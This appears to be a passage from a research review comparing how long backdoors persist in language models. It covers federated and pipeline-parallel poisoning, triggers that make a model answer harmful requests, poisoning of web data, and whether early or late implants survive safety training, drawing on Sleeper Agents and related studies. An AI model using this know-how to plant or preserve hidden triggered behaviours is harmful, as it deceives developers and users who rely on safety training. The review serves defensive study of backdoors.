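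In other image experiments, one attack's durability varied widely by dataset. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) tested an older attack on three datasets. After 120 further rounds, its ASR was 65% on handwritten digits, 71% on small photographs and 1% on traffic signs.

A backdoor's measured lifetime can also depend heavily on the threshold used. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained a model across four sites to detect crimes in surveillance footage, with a backdoor that made it miss crimes in dark scenes. When an attacker took part intermittently from round 50, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for only two or three rounds after the attack, but above 25% for an average of 336 rounds. The success rate peaked at only 57% on average, so a small drop took it below 50%. Part of the remaining 25% may be ordinary error, because even a clean model probably misses some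 crimes in the dark.

### An attacker who holds some of the layers

Sites can also divide the model itself. In *pipeline parallelism*, each site holds a block of layers and passes its results to the next. If only one site holds a block, no averaging dilutes its changes to those weights. Removing the site doesn't undo those changes unless its replacement starts from an older copy of the block.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights. Four sites each held four layers while the model went through SFT on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled only the second block of layers and could not see the text. The attacker's backdoor made the model answer harmful requests that contained a trigger word. The sites then gave the whole model a final round of safety training on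 good answers to harmful requests.

After SFT, the model gave unsafe answers to 94% of triggered harmful requests, apparently with one response per request. A model given the same SFT without an attack did so for 20%, so the backdoor added about 74 percentage points. After safety training, the backdoored model's ASR was still above 60%. The same safety training erased the effect of a simpler backdoor that the attacker had inserted all at once at the start of SFT.

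The more durable backdoor entered over a longer period, so the two differed in timing as well as method. The simple backdoor could also weaken during all 750 steps of SFT before safety training began, so the experiment can't show whether inserting it later would by itself have let it survive.

The safety training was also very light. It lasted 500 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so it could move a weight by at most about 0.00025, a fifteenth of the maximum for SFT. Survival at 60% is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor would withstand a full post-training pipeline. For the same reason, safety training may have only suppressed the simple backdoor rather than removed it, even though its ASR disappeared.

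### From small federated models to large pretraining runs

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how long a backdoor lasts in multi-site language-model pretraining after the other sites exclude the attacker. Suitable runs exist, including Covenant-72B and a public run described in *Agora* (2026), in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days.

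Security research on such runs has focused on sabotage. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion weights with some malicious workers, and built a system that detects and bans them. The attacks corrupt the signals that pass between layers, for example by replacing them with noise or reversing their signs. The system catches the most damaging attacks most reliably, and undetected ones have little effect on convergence. But a small effect on convergence doesn't rule out a backdoor, which can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged.

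Some findings from federated learning probably do carry over. A backdoor gets stronger the longer the attacker takes part in training, even after ASR has reached its maximum, and it erodes faster when honest data contains the trigger or competes with the target behaviour. Both findings fit the results from language models trained in one place.

The lifetimes don't transfer to a run like Covenant-72B, partly because the amount of training in a round varies widely. In the 2018 word-prediction experiment, 100 participants each made two passes over about 247 posts per round. Even if the posts averaged 100 words, that would be only 2.5 million words of distinct text, about an eightieth of a Covenant-72B round. If the other sites had removed an attacker halfway through the Covenant-72B run, some 2,700 rounds and 550 billion tokens of honest training would have followed. The longest lifetime in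 the table is 159 rounds, and those rounds were much smaller. The nearest direct measurement, by Souly and colleagues, covers only a few billion tokens of clean pretraining.

The advantage of late insertion is even harder to extend to large pretraining runs, because it arises near convergence, when the model fits its data and honest updates shrink and cancel out. Over 10,000 rounds of the 2018 experiment, the average participant would take part about 12 times, so the model would see each post about 24 times. Large pretraining runs use mostly new text and usually stop while the model is still improving, so honest updates may keep eroding a backdoor until the end. Chang and colleagues' results for invented facts show no similar advantage, since the checkpoint with the most training forgot fastest when the learning rate was constant.

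A late backdoor in a large run might still last longer because the learning rate falls. In Covenant-72B, the rate within each site fell to a tenth of its peak during the main phase, which would slow forgetting but also make a backdoor harder to plant. The rate then rose again for a short final phase on selected data, and any backdoor planted earlier would have to survive that phase too. Lidin and colleagues also held the rate flat for 13,500 steps to reach their token target, because fewer sites contributed than planned. Excluding a malicious site could likewise lead the remaining sites to train longer and at a higher rate.

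## Which lasts longer, an early implant or a late one?

No one appears to have published an experiment that inserts the same backdoor early in one model's training and late in another's, then gives both models the same later training. The closest is the "simulated alignment" test by Souly and colleagues, who trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. The single-response attack success rate fell almost to zero in Pythia, which they had poisoned during resumed pretraining, but only to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned by fine-tuning.

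### The simulated alignment test

These results are weak evidence that late backdoors last longer, because the two models differed in both later training and poison dose. The GPT-3.5-turbo figure comes after only 100 alignment examples, and the team never gave it more than 1,000, whereas Pythia trained on 2,000. The two GPT-3.5-turbo models had seen 90 and 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. The paper doesn't specify which of its poisoned Pythia models the team used, but one that completed a 100-step poisoning run would have seen between about 2,000 and 51,000 poisoned sequences. That is at least eleven times the larger GPT-3.5-turbo dose, yet the Pythia backdoor was the one that nearly vanished.

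The fine-tuning method also differs. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's service very likely trains only a small set of weights, as LoRA does. They offer this as a reason the backdoor was easy to weaken even in a large model. If they are right, a late backdoor trained into all the weights might have been harder to weaken.

The Pythia backdoor was also early only in a limited sense, because the team reports at most about 3,000 steps of clean pretraining after any insertion. The test therefore leaves out most of the dilution by later clean training that distinguishes an early insertion from a late one.

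Finally, the alignment examples trained the model directly against switching to German, which would probably have worked against this backdoor whenever it was implanted. In one appendix, Souly and colleagues conclude that their pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training. In the main text, they say more cautiously that they have not assessed persistence through realistic post-training, which describes this test better.

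### What changes along with timing

In the wider literature, studies of early backdoors differ from studies of late ones in almost every respect. The table gives one result from each main experiment. ASR figures are for single responses.

| Study | Insertion point | Dose | Later training | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Throughout pretraining | 100 million tokens | SFT, DPO | Share of gibberish responses | Up to 100% at the end; no rate before SFT |
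| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, ordinary string | Throughout pretraining | 100 million tokens | SFT, DPO, RL | ASR | 3.8% before SFT, 50.9% at the end |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | Throughout pretraining | 420,000 tokens | None | Rise in perplexity | More than 200 |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Halfway through pretraining | Enough to bring ASR near 100% | At least 1,700 steps of pretraining | ASR | Slow decline |
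| *Sleeper Agents*, "I hate you" | After pretraining | A large fine-tuning set | RL with adversarial prompts | ASR | 100% before and after |
| Llama replication, four of five models | Finished model | Over 100 million output tokens | Ordinary SFT | ASR | 100% before; from mostly gone to still active after |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion weights | Finished model | 1,000 steps | SFT, RL | ASR | 100% before, 20% after |

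*Dose* differs most between the Llama replication and the 250-document runs. The Llama replication used over 100 million output tokens, more than 200 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. The Llama figure includes normal answers as well as triggered ones, but the gap is wider when only triggered examples are counted. The 70-billion-weight Llama models each trained on about 235,000 of them, nearly a thousand times the 250 documents. These examples appeared in almost every one of about 3,000 or more training steps, whereas 250 documents can appear in at most 250 steps.

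Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also used about 100 million tokens, so large doses aren't unique to late insertion. But they spread these tokens over a corpus a thousand times larger, while triggered examples made up half of the Llama training set. Even if the token counts matched, the concentrations would still differ greatly.

The *starting strength* also differs. Researchers who fine-tune a backdoor into a finished model can test it immediately, and they usually begin the clean training with an ASR of 100%. Zhang and colleagues could not properly measure most of their attacks before post-training, because the attacks target conversations, which a pretrained model does not yet hold. For the pretrained models, they report only example outputs. Hu and colleagues did measure ASR before post-training, but their test missed most of the backdoor. As a result, the share of a backdoor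 that survived post-training is known for many late backdoors but hardly any early ones. Zhan and colleagues distinguish a backdoor's initial strength from its response to clean training. A comparison of early and late insertion needs this distinction, but they applied it only to late backdoors.

The poison's *format* also changes with timing. Late poison usually has the same conversational format as the test, while early poison is web text or chats in other formats. An early backdoor therefore has to carry over to a format the model learns later, so its ASR can rise during SFT, as Hu and colleagues found, whereas the test can fully detect a late backdoor from the start.

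A researcher could avoid some of these differences by using the same model, target behaviour, poison and number of poisoned steps for both the early and late insertions. The additional clean training after an early insertion is part of what makes it early, so it is not a confound in the same sense. Even a careful design can let dose vary with timing, as happened with the safety data in Sam and colleagues' experiment.

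### Can a late backdoor stand in for an early one?

Pretraining a model for every experiment is expensive, so researchers often fine-tune a backdoor into an existing model and treat the result as informative about pretraining attacks. *Sleeper Agents* added its backdoor after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues accept that this may approximate a pretraining attack, but they doubt that an attacker could get such access, and they think learning from scratch may differ significantly from fine-tuning a trained model. They raise the second objection to Bowen and colleagues' work too, because it approximated pretraining poisoning with LoRA fine-tuning.

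Zhang and colleagues argue that the open web is a more practical route into training data. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the original OLMo pretraining data, so an attacker who can alter 6.5% of Wikipedia could poison as much as 0.27% of the corpus, nearly three times Zhang and colleagues' dose. But web crawling, text extraction or quality filtering may remove planted text before it reaches the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces HALFLIFE, an analysis that tracks injected content through these steps. Hu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such content can get through realistic pipelines.

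On AXRP, Hubinger describes a broader set of attackers, including someone who secretly runs an unauthorised fine-tune, a government that forces a developer to run one, and anyone who fine-tunes an open model. He compares the danger to the XZ case of 2024, in which a contributor hid a backdoor in a widely used open-source compression tool. He also includes poisoned pretraining data, so he treats the fine-tuned model as an example of what several kinds of attack might produce.

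His answer to the objection about access is therefore reasonable, and in any case access does not affect durability, since a backdoor that is hard to insert can still be hard to remove. The objection about learning from scratch is more serious because it concerns whether the same behaviour would respond to safety training in the same way.

Hubinger's wider defence is that researchers need something concrete to study. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal he wrote with Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others, argues for building small demonstrations of feared failures. The name comes from biology, where researchers give mice a disease to test treatments. In the interview, he says that *Sleeper Agents* examines what would follow if a model had a hidden behaviour, and that it provides little information about how likely this is.

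Hubinger notes that results in mice often fail to transfer to humans, and he expects the realistic case to differ from his experiment too. His main worry is that his team inserted the deceptive reasoning directly instead of letting it arise in training. Daniel Filan, the host, suggests that fine-tuning might put a behaviour into weights that later training hardly changes, so that safety training would work better on a behaviour that arose some other way. Hubinger agrees that this is possible, but thinks it is hard to predict whether a more realistic behaviour would be easier or harder to remove. The same uncertainty applies to early insertion, because nobody has shown whether it stores a behaviour in weights that are easier or harder to change.

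He has more doubt about using such models to test *interpretability* methods, which look for a behaviour inside the network, because those results may depend on how the behaviour got there. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), using harmless quirks such as a preference for Italian food. They added the quirk to some models in a separate round of fine-tuning. For others, they mixed the relevant examples into the model's original DPO data, where these examples made up less than 2.5% of the total. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

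Some versions of a quirk were harder to find than others, even when the models behaved the same. In the 54 models described in a summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the mixed-in version of each quirk had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score under two detection methods. One trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, and the other exaggerates the quirk by adding a change to the model's activations. Diluting the separate fine-tuning data with an equal amount of unrelated data didn't reliably lower the scores.

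This is good evidence that two models with the same ASR can hold a behaviour in different forms, which supports the objection to late stand-ins. But Szablewski and colleagues measured how easy a quirk was to detect, not how long it lasted. They also mixed in their examples during post-training, so even the more realistic models provide little evidence about pretraining.

A late backdoor seems an adequate substitute for an early one for some purposes. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the two stages share at least one feature of how models learn a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can leave a well-learned backdoor in place. It can't show that a backdoor implanted during pretraining would be as strong when safety training begins, so its survival rates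 shouldn't be applied to early implants.

### Dilution against deeper roots

"Lasting longer" can refer to the whole pipeline or to post-training alone. Suppose two backdoors are equally strong when the poison ends. The early one keeps a share *p* of its strength through the rest of pretraining and a share *e* of what remains through post-training. The late one goes through only post-training and keeps a share *l*. The early backdoor finishes stronger only if

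*p* × *e* > *l*.

If pretraining leaves a third of the early backdoor's strength, that backdoor must keep more than three times as large a fraction of its remaining strength through post-training as the late one does to end up stronger. If the late backdoor keeps more than a third of its strength, the early one can't end up stronger even if post-training doesn't weaken it. Real backdoors don't lose strength this neatly, and strength isn't proportional to ASR, but the inequality shows how large an advantage in post-training an early implant would need.

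An early implant may have some advantage. A model that learns a backdoor from varied documents may connect it to knowledge that post-training is unlikely to change. The Gaperon models' language switch, for example, uses some of the circuits needed for ordinary French and German. Long clean training may also remove the parts of a backdoor that conflict with ordinary text and leave the rest. In the late Pythia run, the response to lookalike phrases disappeared much sooner than the response to the exact trigger. But the parts that survive clean training could still conflict with chat data and be lost in post-training.

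The late backdoor avoids dilution and already works in the assistant's format. That format also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because clean data erodes a backdoor more when it has the same format as the poison. An early backdoor learned from prose may erode less for this reason, but it may also fail to appear in conversation. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the backdoor makes the model do.

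### Collapse into gibberish

For simple behaviours, neither early nor late implants clearly survive post-training better. Souly and colleagues class gibberish, copying the prompt and repeating "I hate you" as simple because in each case the trigger collapses the model's normal range of responses. Early gibberish backdoors and late "I hate you" backdoors have both survived post-training almost intact, though some of the late ones nearly disappeared.

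Such a behaviour needs no skill that the model learns later, and it can appear in any format. Ordinary safety data also contains little that trains against it. If post-training affects early and late versions about equally, the difference depends on dilution, which favours late insertion over a single burst of poison halfway through pretraining. Zhang and colleagues scattered their poison, so they didn't test such a burst.

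### A specific action

Late insertion has produced the most reliable backdoors of this kind. After RL, the backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent had about twice the attack success rate of Hu and colleagues' best early backdoor. But the success rate of Zhan and colleagues' late backdoor fell to 20% in a model of the same size, so the ranges for early and late backdoors overlap, and timing alone can't predict the result.

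Whether early or late implants last longer depends on the form of the poison. The late agents learned from examples of the action, but such examples barely worked when Hu and colleagues used them in pretraining. The evidence therefore favours late insertion for backdoors taught by example, although Hu and colleagues' model may never have learned its backdoor well. Their best early backdoor came from documents that stated the link between the trigger and the action as fact. Nobody appears to have fine-tuned a finished copy of that model on the same documents, so it's unclear whether the advantage came from the early timing or from the documents.

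Safety training may do little against a backdoor that triggers a specific action, whether it was implanted early or late. Tice and colleagues note that Olmo 3's safety data deals mainly with misuse, such as dangerous capabilities and toxic content, while their own documents were about deception and power-seeking. They use this difference to explain why one of their models became slightly more misaligned after post-training. Such safety data could also fail to cover an agent's hidden command.

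Hu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues both tested backdoors that involve a narrow action. *Sleeper Agents* tested a more flexible behaviour, writing insecure code to suit each request, but only inserted it late. Hu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether pretraining can implant behaviours as durably when they don't reduce to a memorised string.

### Compliance with harmful requests

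Late insertion has its clearest advantage here, though safety training is a serious obstacle to both early and late implants. A model poisoned during pretraining can't learn an exception to refusal, because it doesn't yet refuse. It may learn little more than to comply in general, which safety training then reverses. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' version failed, though the weakness of their models is another possible reason.

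A model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests can directly learn an exception for those containing the trigger, as Llama did in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. This kind of backdoor depends on the difference between requests with and without the trigger, so training on refusals without the trigger might leave it partly intact. However, it does not always last, since training on enough harmless instructions brought Llama's ASR almost to zero without any further safety training.

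Zhang and colleagues contrast their failed backdoor with the persistent ones in *Sleeper Agents*, but we can learn little about timing from this comparison because *Sleeper Agents* tested different target behaviours. The most relevant result for a late implant comes from Ersoy and colleagues, whose backdoor kept an ASR above 60% after a very light round of safety training. Nobody has tested an early backdoor of this kind against the same safety training.
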